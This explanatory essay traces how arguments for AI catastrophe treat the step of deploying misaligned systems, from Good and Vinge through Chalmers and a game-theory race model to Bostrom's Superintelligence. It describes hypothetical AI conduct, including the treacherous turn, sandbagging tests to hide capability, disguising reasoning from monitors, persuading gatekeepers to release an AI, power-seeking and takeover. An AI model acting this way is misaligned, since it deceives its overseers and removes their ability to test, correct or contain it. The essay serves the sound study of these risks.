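# How the AI catastrophe argument came to state the deployment step explicitly

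## What the deployment step is

In arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe, the deployment step is the claim that people will put misaligned AI systems to real use. A misaligned system is one whose objectives differ, in ways that matter, from the ones its makers intended. These arguments usually start from the claim that people will find it hard to build very capable AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. They conclude that misaligned systems will do enormous harm, up to the permanent loss of human control over the future. The deployment step connects the two claims. Since the 1960s, some writers on AI risk have left it out, some have taken it for granted, and some have argued for it at length.

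*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review by three philosophers, calls the fear behind these arguments the Problem of Power-Seeking: under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest treatment of how such systems come to be used, including a chapter on deployment. It helps to begin with the report's definitions, because using any of the defined terms loosely can hide the deployment step.

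### Misalignment, deployment and power

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money after misjudging a share price is not misaligned, because it was pursuing the right objective. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee who may be very good at the job but steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation.

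A system can also be misaligned in some situations and harmless in all the others. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if it would not misbehave in this way on any physically possible input, and "practically aligned" if it does not misbehave on the inputs it will actually receive. A system that is not fully aligned may therefore never cause trouble, provided its users keep it away from the situations that would make it misbehave. Evidence that full alignment is difficult is thus weaker evidence of future harm than it may seem.

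Deployment moves an AI system out of development and testing and into a position of real-world influence. This influence can be indirect, as when a system only gives advice but people follow it. A company that lets an AI system run part of the company's research has also deployed it, even without a public launch. For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment, but he notes that it is often a process in which many separate decisions each give a system somewhat more influence. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, which a few people could use at first and a wider public later, through an interface that OpenAI still controlled. A dangerous system may therefore be released through a series of small decisions that each looked reasonable to the person who made it, without anyone deciding to release a dangerous system.

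Instrumental power-seeking means seeking power because it helps with something else. Money, computing capacity, influence over people and continuing to operate are useful for a very wide range of goals, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to seek them whatever its goal is. Carlsmith lists five such intermediate aims: preserving oneself, protecting one's goals from change, becoming more capable, getting better technology, and getting more resources. He takes the list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who followed the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

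In a small-scale demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither for touching the objects. Both teams learned to take control of the objects anyway, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The experiment is suggestive at best, because the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and nobody tried to train this behavior out of them.

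One objection is that most people plan and understand their situation well but don't especially want power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much they would have to give up to get it. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He regards the link between misaligned goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false, and lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

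### Where the gap falls

With those terms in hand, the argument can be written as a short chain:

1. People will become able to build AI systems that are capable enough to be dangerous and that make plans in pursuit of goals.
2. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones.
3. Misaligned systems of this kind will come to have real influence in the world.
4. Some of those systems will use their influence to seek power over people.
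5. People will fail to stop them, and will lose control for good.

Deleting line 3 leaves a gap in the argument between a claim about how hard a piece of engineering is and a claim about what machines do once they are deployed. The difficulty of building a safe version of a technology does not imply that people will use the unsafe version.

Carlsmith illustrates the point with aircraft. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, most people would stop flying after a few early accidents, so there would not be constant crashes. People adjust how they use a technology to how safe it is, and they adjust more when the stakes are higher. He similarly expects that if nobody can give a household cleaning robot the right objectives, it will probably not sell, and so will not kill many cats.

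Companies also have a financial reason to avoid deploying unsafe products. Carlsmith puts the direct cost to Boeing of the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. For the worst failures, the incentive is also personal, since everyone who works on a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. Anyone who accepts line 3 has to explain why these incentives would not be enough.

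Omitting line 3 also distorts any estimate of the argument's probability. If each line gets a probability that assumes the earlier lines are true, the overall probability is the product of them all, and an omitted line is treated as certain. If, for illustration, each of the other four lines gets 80%, the product is about 41%. Including line 3 at 50% lowers it to about 20%.

The aircraft comparison, however, relies on three assumptions. Passengers can find out that planes crash, because crashes are public and a plane cannot behave better during inspection than in service. Most of the people who would die in a crash chose to fly. And a plane stays on the ground unless someone flies it. An AI system might differ from a plane in any of these ways, and each difference gives a separate way to fill the gap.

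### Error, accepted risk and escape

The makers may release a system in good faith because they are mistaken about how it will behave. Carlsmith allows for two ways this could happen. The system might behave well under test because good behaviour gets it deployed, which is the idea behind Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Or its good behaviour might be genuine but fail to carry over to situations that the tests left out.

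The makers of an AI system may instead know about the danger and deploy the system anyway. A driver who knows the tyres are worn will often still take the car when a shift starts in half an hour. The driver wants to get to work, the chance of a crash on any one morning is small, and part of the cost of a crash would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. The makers might reason similarly if they expect profit, military advantage, or a cure for some disease, and think that any misbehaviour will be rare or easy to contain. They might also expect to benefit from the system before it starts to misbehave.

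Error and accepted risk shade into each other, since hardly anyone is simply certain that a system is safe or that it is not. Carlsmith divides a deployment decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and which costs and benefits they count. A toy calculation shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability the makers assign to misalignment, *B* the benefit to them if the system is sound, and *L* the loss to them if it is not. Ignoring any profit from a misaligned system, deployment looks worthwhile to them when

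(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

Mistaken makers underestimate *p*. Makers who accept the risk may estimate *p* correctly and still find that the inequality holds, because *L* includes only their own share of the damage. With invented figures of 10% for *p*, 1 for *B* and 5 for *L*, the expected benefit is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.5, so they deploy. If the loss to everybody is 1,000, the expected loss to society is 100, and society would have wanted them to stop. Better testing would help makers who underestimate *p*, but it would do very little to stop those who accept the risk.

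The remaining possibility is that nobody releases the system. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for an AI system that breaks out of its training environment, or otherwise gains influence over the outside world, before anyone has decided to use it. Its makers' care in deciding whether to release it makes no difference in this case, because they never get to make that decision. This possibility secures line 3 of the chain without showing that the deployment step is true. Someone who relies on escape doesn't have to explain why companies would behave recklessly, but does have to show that a system could get out of the environment where its makers keep it, and could do a great deal once it had.

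### Absent, implied, or stated and defended

Any text that argues from "hard to align" to "harm in the world" has to close this gap. Judging how well an author did so requires a careful account of what it means for a premise to be missing, a problem logicians have studied at length.

Analysing an argument usually starts with rewriting it as a list of premises and a conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* calls standardizing. Its example comes from a newspaper report about a man who organised dog fights. A Humane Society co-ordinator supported a prison sentence because the usual minor penalties would not deter him. When written out, the argument also needs the premises that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better, which the co-ordinator plainly relied on but did not state.

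In *Unstated Premises*, Burke (1985) reports the philosopher Robert Ennis's distinction between assumptions an argument needs in order to be good and assumptions its author actually used. Whether an author used an assumption is a question about the author, and Ennis would settle it by asking what best explains the author's words, given what is known about the author and the context. This distinction provides a test for the deployment step.

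The step is *absent* when the argument needs it and nothing in the text suggests that the author had it in mind. It is *implied* when other things the author wrote make sense only if misaligned systems are in use. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the argument under the headings of capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. Under misalignment, it describes goals that match the intended ones in training and diverge once the systems are deployed. Somebody must have deployed them, but none of the headings covers the decision to do so. The step is *stated and defended* when the author writes it down as a claim and gives reasons that an opponent could dispute. An author can also list the step as an assumption without arguing for it, which at least shows critics which claim to dispute.

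A defence has to do more than state the missing link. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". Burke points out that this is always the weakest addition that makes the argument valid, so it is at least as plausible as any other. But it is useless, because judging it is the same task as judging the original inference. Here it would be "if safe AI is hard to build, unsafe AI will be used". An author who writes only that has identified the gap, but to fill it has to say something about error, accepted risk or escape.

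The test is easy to misuse on older texts. The philosopher Trudy Govier warns in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that readers who want to be fair to an author tend to rebuild the argument into one they find cogent, and that the rebuilt argument's cogency is not evidence that the author meant it. A reader who knows the later literature on competition between AI companies can easily read competition into an early essay that never mentions it. *Implicit Premises*, a section of a W. W. Norton logic textbook, helps guard against this by requiring an implicit premise to work together with something the author said and treating an independent addition as a new line of argument.

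Govier also reports a more radical complaint, made by Don Levi in 1995, that premises only go "missing" because analysts insist on turning ordinary writing into lists of premises. This complaint has some merit when the text is a speculative essay or a popular talk whose author never set out to give a complete proof. Marking the deployment step "absent" in such a text means that a later reader would have to add it before relying on the argument, and need not be a criticism of the author. The label is also wrong for some texts that don't mention release. If an author argues that a system would take control from inside the laboratory, the argument doesn't require a decision to deploy, and the part to examine is the account of how the system gets out.

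## 1965 to 2013: early warnings and the first race model

In 1951, Alan Turing briefly warned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk). The passage starts after machines have begun to think and describes no human decisions. Much of the writing of the next sixty years starts at about the same point, though a few authors asked why people would go ahead.

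### Good and the docile machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later authors built on this mechanism. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

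Good opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he wasn't trying to warn people off. According to an article on Gizmodo, later authors almost always drop both that opening sentence and the condition about docility. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), for one, ends his quotation in *The Singularity* just before the condition. The shortened passage simply promises a benefit, whereas Good made that benefit depend on the machine being docile and left open what happens if it isn't.

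Good had been blunter a few years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The human choice in this passage is the designers' choice of aim, and Good doesn't discuss there whether anyone would keep using a machine whose aim had come out wrong.

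Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might train a machine much as they bring up a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, then teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He guessed that this would happen by 1978. Machines with the right "motivation" could then offer political and economic advice. He worried that people might ignore the advice, so he wanted it to be sensible and the machines to be housed in boxes impressive enough to give them status.

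The same essay mentions rivalry between states but doesn't present it as a reason for haste. Good thought there should eventually be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built one each, he supposed that the rival machines would meet at a summit conference and decide between themselves to merge. The tone is playful, so the passage is weak evidence of his views on policy.

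These passages omit the deployment step, which Good did not need because he was not arguing that catastrophe was likely. He wanted people to use the machine and assumed they would. But his condition that the machine tell people how to control it raises a difficulty that matters for later versions of the argument. People would have to consult the machine and trust its answer before they had it under control. On Carlsmith's definition, a system whose advice people follow already has real-world influence, so they would have deployed the machine in order to find out how to make it safe. Good did not draw that conclusion himself.

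### Vinge on competition

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge asked whether people could simply decline to build greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. He quoted Good's sentence, including its condition, but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

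He answered that people could not avoid it. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He thought the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation was so compelling that a law or custom against the advance would only ensure that somebody else made it first.

Vinge's account contains an early form of the deployment step and gives a reason for it that an opponent can dispute. The people in his account see the danger but carry on because they expect that stopping would only put them behind.

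Vinge's argument from competition is weaker than it looks for the most extreme dangers. Getting a new machine tool or most weapons before a competitor is an advantage, but there is no advantage in being first to get a machine that will destroy its owner along with everybody else. A government that truly feared this outcome would not want to win, and would want its rivals to abstain too. Such a race continues only if at least some competitors doubt the danger, believe they can contain it, or regard a rival's victory as about as bad as the disaster itself. Vinge did not say which of these he had in mind, and they call for different remedies.

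Vinge came closer to the question of deployment when he discussed safety measures. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed restricting superhuman machines with rules or physically confining them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. In this scenario, people have a safe machine but choose the unsafe one because it can do more.

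A company's incentive to skip the rules then depends on how much they reduce its machine's performance. It has little to gain from skipping rules that make the machine 1% less useful, but may find it hard to resist skipping rules that make it half as useful. Vinge presented the point as likely but did not estimate the size of the loss.

He argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment about a person locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. A year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters, so the masters would have to judge advice that the prisoner had spent months preparing. They would choose to follow it without knowing that this would release the prisoner.

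Vinge also thought the decisive moment might not look like a decision. He imagined researchers who believed they were only adjusting some parameters, and whose earlier models had shown no sign of life. He left people almost no say over whether they build greater-than-human intelligence, but he wrote that they start the process and can influence the conditions under which it starts. He also urged more work on combining human and computer abilities as another route to greater intelligence.

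### The AI-box experiments

In Vinge's scenario, the AI's masters free it without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that an AI much more intelligent than a human could persuade a person, using only text, to release it knowingly. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was answering people who proposed to keep an AI on sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Some said they could not imagine anything that would make them let it out, so he offered to test this.

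Yudkowsky played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand never to release the AI. If he didn't release it, Yudkowsky would pay him a small sum.

In 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI in two games against gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let the AI out. The game with McFadzean lasted about four hours, according to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002). He later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, so gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games.

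The players had agreed on little beforehand except secrecy and the minimum time. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote out fuller rules, and said that he had kept to the ones for the AI's side in both games:

- The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and may not win by trickery. The gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to let the AI out.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may resist by any other means, including illogical argument and flat refusal.
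- Neither player may ever reveal what they said, apart from the outcome.

Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that anyone who read a transcript would say that it would not have convinced *them*. The secrecy also means that nobody else can examine how he did it. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and suggested that further games might use a committee of gatekeepers, as a real project might.

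### Drives that arise by default

The argument also had to explain why a confined system would try to get out. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, both from 2008, became the usual references for why an AI might be dangerous without anyone intending it. Omohundro argued that systems that pursue goals develop aims such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources unless their designers take care to prevent it.

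Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, that such a system could be dangerous without being hostile to anyone. Because resources are scarce, a machine that is indifferent to people may still take what they need to live.

Drives of this kind support the claim that misaligned systems would seek power if they had influence in the world, but they don't show that people would give such systems that influence. "By default" describes what designers get if they take no precautions, and people who had seen a system hoard resources in the laboratory could still switch it off. The drives better support an argument that relies on escape, since a system with a goal and few resources has something to gain from escaping.

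### Chalmers and the decision not to build

Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument, and in doing so he gave human refusal an unusual place. He used AI for artificial intelligence at human level or above, AI+ for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

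1. Barring what he calls "defeaters", AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, with the same exception.

Chalmers concluded that AI++ will eventually exist unless a defeater stops the process. He deliberately allowed more time for this than many people who expected an intelligence explosion, who thought it was only decades away.

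A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers mentioned disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He reasoned that someone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Capacity can therefore go unused because circumstances are bad, as after a nuclear war, or because motivation is lacking, as when humans decide not to build AI.

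This makes human choice an exception to the argument instead of one of its premises. Suppose someone says that a kettle will boil within three minutes unless somebody unplugs it. The claim can be true even in a house where somebody always unplugs the kettle, because it only describes what kettles do when left alone. Predicting how often this one boils requires a further premise about the people in the house.

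Chalmers argued that superintelligence is likely if no defeater occurs. Its overall likelihood also depends on how likely defeaters are, and he acknowledged that his argument left this out. He said that considerations internal to AI could not rule defeaters out, although people might argue on other grounds about how likely they were.

He also kept the exception narrow. If a defeater were anything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. A critic who had heard him present the argument in a talk understood the word in this broad sense, in a commentary published by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). His published article excludes this reading. For example, if intelligence turned out to have a ceiling slightly above the human level, that would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

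The narrow definition does not suit human choice well. Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. Because he treated motivation as a possible defeater, his three premises did not have to settle what people, or their machines, would want to do. Prinz (2013), restating the argument, listed natural disasters and a lack of motivation together as examples of defeaters. That grouping makes a decision not to build look like an interruption from outside, when some people would have to decide to go ahead at every stage.

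As evidence about those decisions, Chalmers reported a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Someone asked whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power created AI first. Vinge had made the same argument. An informal discussion at one academy is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it shows that the reasoning comes naturally to people outside AI research.

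On design, Chalmers thought that an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own might pose fewer risks, at least in the hands of a responsible controller. He expected this solution to be unstable in the long run, because people would eventually build more autonomous systems. He again raised the problem of competition, warning that financial, intellectual or military rivalry might lead people to ignore safety constraints, but he largely set aside the practical problem of imposing them. His three premises concern whether superintelligence will exist, and he left open whether that would be good or bad. He therefore didn't need a premise about deploying misaligned systems, though an author who adds to his conclusion that superintelligence will be catastrophic does need one.

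### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, turned the intuition about competition into a small piece of game theory. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, and each can gain ground by skimping on precautions. The model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with all values equally likely.
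- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

The number *e* measures the teams' enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, whereas cutting corners decides the race when µ is small.

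Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They picture teams reaching this equilibrium gradually, each lowering its precautions a little in response to the others.

#### Two teams that know each other's strength

The working is simplest when every team knows every capability. Suppose that there are two teams, and that the leader's capability exceeds the other's by *D*. If the leader works at safety level *s*, the other team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − *D*, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the team that lost gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking is worthwhile only when

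*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

Under the paper's rule, the highest safety level the leader can justify is therefore *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

If the lead is *D* = 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. It would prefer that almost 10% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at zero.

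With enmity of 0.4 and the same lead, safety rises to 0.5. At that level the other team expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind and slightly less than 0.3 from overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader raised safety to 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.36 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the race would resume. When enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

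The example also shows what the teams lose by competing. With enmity of 0.4, the leader expects a payoff of 0.5 and the other team 0.3. If both could commit to total safety, the leader would still win and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.6, but neither team can bring this about alone. With enmity of 1, the weaker team's payoff is zero whether or not both commit to safety, so it has no reason to sign an agreement.

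#### What raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two other situations as well. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), again with a cap at 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
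|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Risk falls as skill comes to matter more and as enmity falls. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity of 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

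Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. A team that knows nothing has neither reason. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1, however, the race is safer when the teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, so full information is not always the worst case. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

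Based on these results, they suggested that groups could merge, build trust, share technology or agree on common aims, and that funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Secrecy could help in some conditions, but they noted that it might also hinder trust. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same worry about the result itself, because teams that learn that ignorance is safer may become secretive and then find it harder to trust one another.

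#### How far the model supports the deployment step

Vinge had not explained why anyone would race towards a disaster that would also strike the winner, and the model partly fills that gap. In the model, a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, and no team is mistaken about the odds. They still cut precautions, because taking some risk improves their chance of beating a rival they would rather not lose to. The teams therefore accept the risk without being stupid, and without imposing it on bystanders, since the model has none.

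The strength of the effect depends heavily on enmity. If a disaster kills everyone, a team with enmity near 1 considers a rival's success about as bad as human extinction. Some governments might feel that way about some enemies, but it is hard to believe that two companies in the same city would. With enmity of 0.05, a lead of only 0.05 is enough for full safety. Anyone who uses the model to show that reckless deployment is likely has to argue that enmity is high or leads are small, or add something that Armstrong and colleagues left out, such as teams that underestimate the danger.

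The race model also has no separate decision to deploy. A team chooses its precautions, finishes first, and then either succeeds or causes a disaster. It cannot examine the finished system, find a problem and leave it switched off. This is a fair simplification for a technology that acts as soon as it exists, but if the makers can test the technology before release, the model omits the stage at which caution would be easiest.

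Armstrong and colleagues assumed the danger in order to study what the teams would choose. They cited Omohundro and Yudkowsky for the claim that the first true AIs could be dangerous without careful control, and assumed some probability of disaster that rises as precautions fall. Most writers on the danger had instead argued at length that such machines would be hazardous, and assumed that somebody would build and use them. The following year Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, published *Superintelligence*, the most influential book to take this approach.

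## 2014: how Superintelligence handles the decision to release an AI

Having set out his main argument for catastrophe, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, concedes that it might seem incredible for anyone to build or release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it. It might seem just as incredible, he adds, that the rest of society would not shut such a project down. An author who relies on the deployment step has to answer both doubts. Bostrom answers with a story about an AI that passes its tests because it understands what the tests are for. The story builds on an argument with roughly these steps:

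1. Once a machine matches human intelligence, it will probably go on to surpass all of humanity within a short time.
2. The first machine to do this may become powerful enough to dominate the world.
3. High intelligence does not bring good values with it, so the machine could have almost any final goal.
4. Almost any final goal gives the machine a reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats. People consist of useful resources, and may also be a threat.
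5. A machine with such a goal will cooperate while it is weak, so its good behaviour does not show that it is safe.

Lines 2 to 4 are Bostrom's own summary. Line 1 comes from an earlier chapter and supports line 2, and line 5 is his reply to the doubt about release. He concludes that existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of future potential, is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

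### The choices each step removes

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the period between the first machine with roughly human intelligence and one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to try different approaches, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people can use existing institutions but cannot build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can do little except what they planned beforehand. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable but possible.

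Bostrom reasons that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into it divided by how strongly it resists improvement. He calls the point where the system starts to supply most of that effort the crossover. In one illustration, people's constant effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The system's growing contribution then cuts the next doubling to 7.5 months, and its capability rises a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover.

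By Bostrom's definitions this takeoff is moderate, and people would have more than a year to notice it, but most of the growth comes at the end. By his equation, the system takes about fifteen and a half months to become ten times as capable as it was at the crossover, but only about a week to go from a hundred times to a thousand times. A government that waited for unmistakable signs could easily wait too long. This result depends on the assumption that the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. If its resistance to improvement stayed constant, its capability would double at regular intervals.

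In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give a computing overhang as another reason control might pass suddenly from people to machines. An overhang exists when computers are already much more powerful than a new AI program needs, so the program can expand as soon as somebody writes it.

A fast enough takeoff gives the leading project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He put the gap between the leading power and the next at one to 60 months for six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites. Even a modest gap could be enough. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches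 the crossover, and can then disable the rival.

If an AI with the wrong goals gains a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can correct the mistake by switching it off or building a better one. Bostrom points out that a failure of this kind can happen at most once. He also thinks that an AI would be more likely than a human government to use such an advantage. The United States did not conquer the world when it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but governments are usually averse to large gambles, their members may turn on each other, and conquest is costly. An AI that acts as a single agent has no factions, and with a large enough technological lead, the cost of conquest could be small.

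Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent. On this view, an AI's makers cannot hope that a clever enough machine will correct their mistakes by working out what is right. He thinks it is technically much easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. The makers still have a choice at this point, since his claim holds only "absent a special effort" to give the machine better goals.

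Bostrom argues that choosing a modest goal for the AI would not avoid the difficulty, because a machine whose goal concerns only one small region of space could still use the resources of other planets to build defences for that region and computers to plan its affairs. A machine calculating pi would likewise have a use for every computer it could build.

Even if these claims hold, the makers can still test the machine before it becomes too strong and decide not to release it.

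### Safer as it gets smarter

In Bostrom's story, AI systems come to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles over years and decades. Accidents happen. For example, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI systems' poor judgement. Some people call for regulation, others for smarter systems, and a few predict disaster. The industry carries on, and the smarter systems crash less often and kill fewer bystanders. People infer from the data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

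A group of researchers then makes progress towards general intelligence. They test their system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm, and gradually raise its intelligence. Its behaviour gives them more and more confidence. Bostrom lists six things that would by then count against anyone who still objected:

- Earlier alarmists have repeatedly been wrong.
- Smarter systems have been safer so far.
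- Large industries have a stake in AI, governments regard it as vital to the economy and to military strength, and prestigious scientists have built careers on it.
- The new technique is exciting, and researchers who have worked towards it for most of a century will not stop now.
- The project has performed some safety rituals, which look responsible and do not slow it down much.
- The system has behaved cooperatively in careful sandbox tests.

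In *Superintelligence*, the test results give "a green light for the final step", and Bostrom goes straight from there to the disaster without describing the decision to release the AI. A shorter version of the passage, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes it in a sentence that is not in the book: "The researchers let the AI out of its sandbox." The shorter version also omits the item about safety rituals, and this omission makes the researchers seem more careful.

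In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an unfriendly AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. It behaves well in the sandbox because it wants the researchers to let it out, and a friendly AI would behave well for the same reason. An unfriendly AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become, and disguise its thinking if it suspected that its makers were monitoring its internal workings.

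The people in this story make two mistakes, and only one results from deception. The record of cars and drones is genuine, but it concerns accidents caused by poor judgement. Better judgement prevents such accidents, but it makes a system with the wrong goals more dangerous. This is Carlsmith's distinction between incompetence and misalignment, and a careful researcher could see that the record is weak evidence about goals. But the AI produced the sandbox results to mislead, so more tests of the same kind would only produce more good results.

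Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This AI did not deceive anybody in its early tests, because it was trying to please the sponsor in the ordinary way. It may start hiding its intentions only when it thinks of the electrodes.

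### How much work the social pressures do

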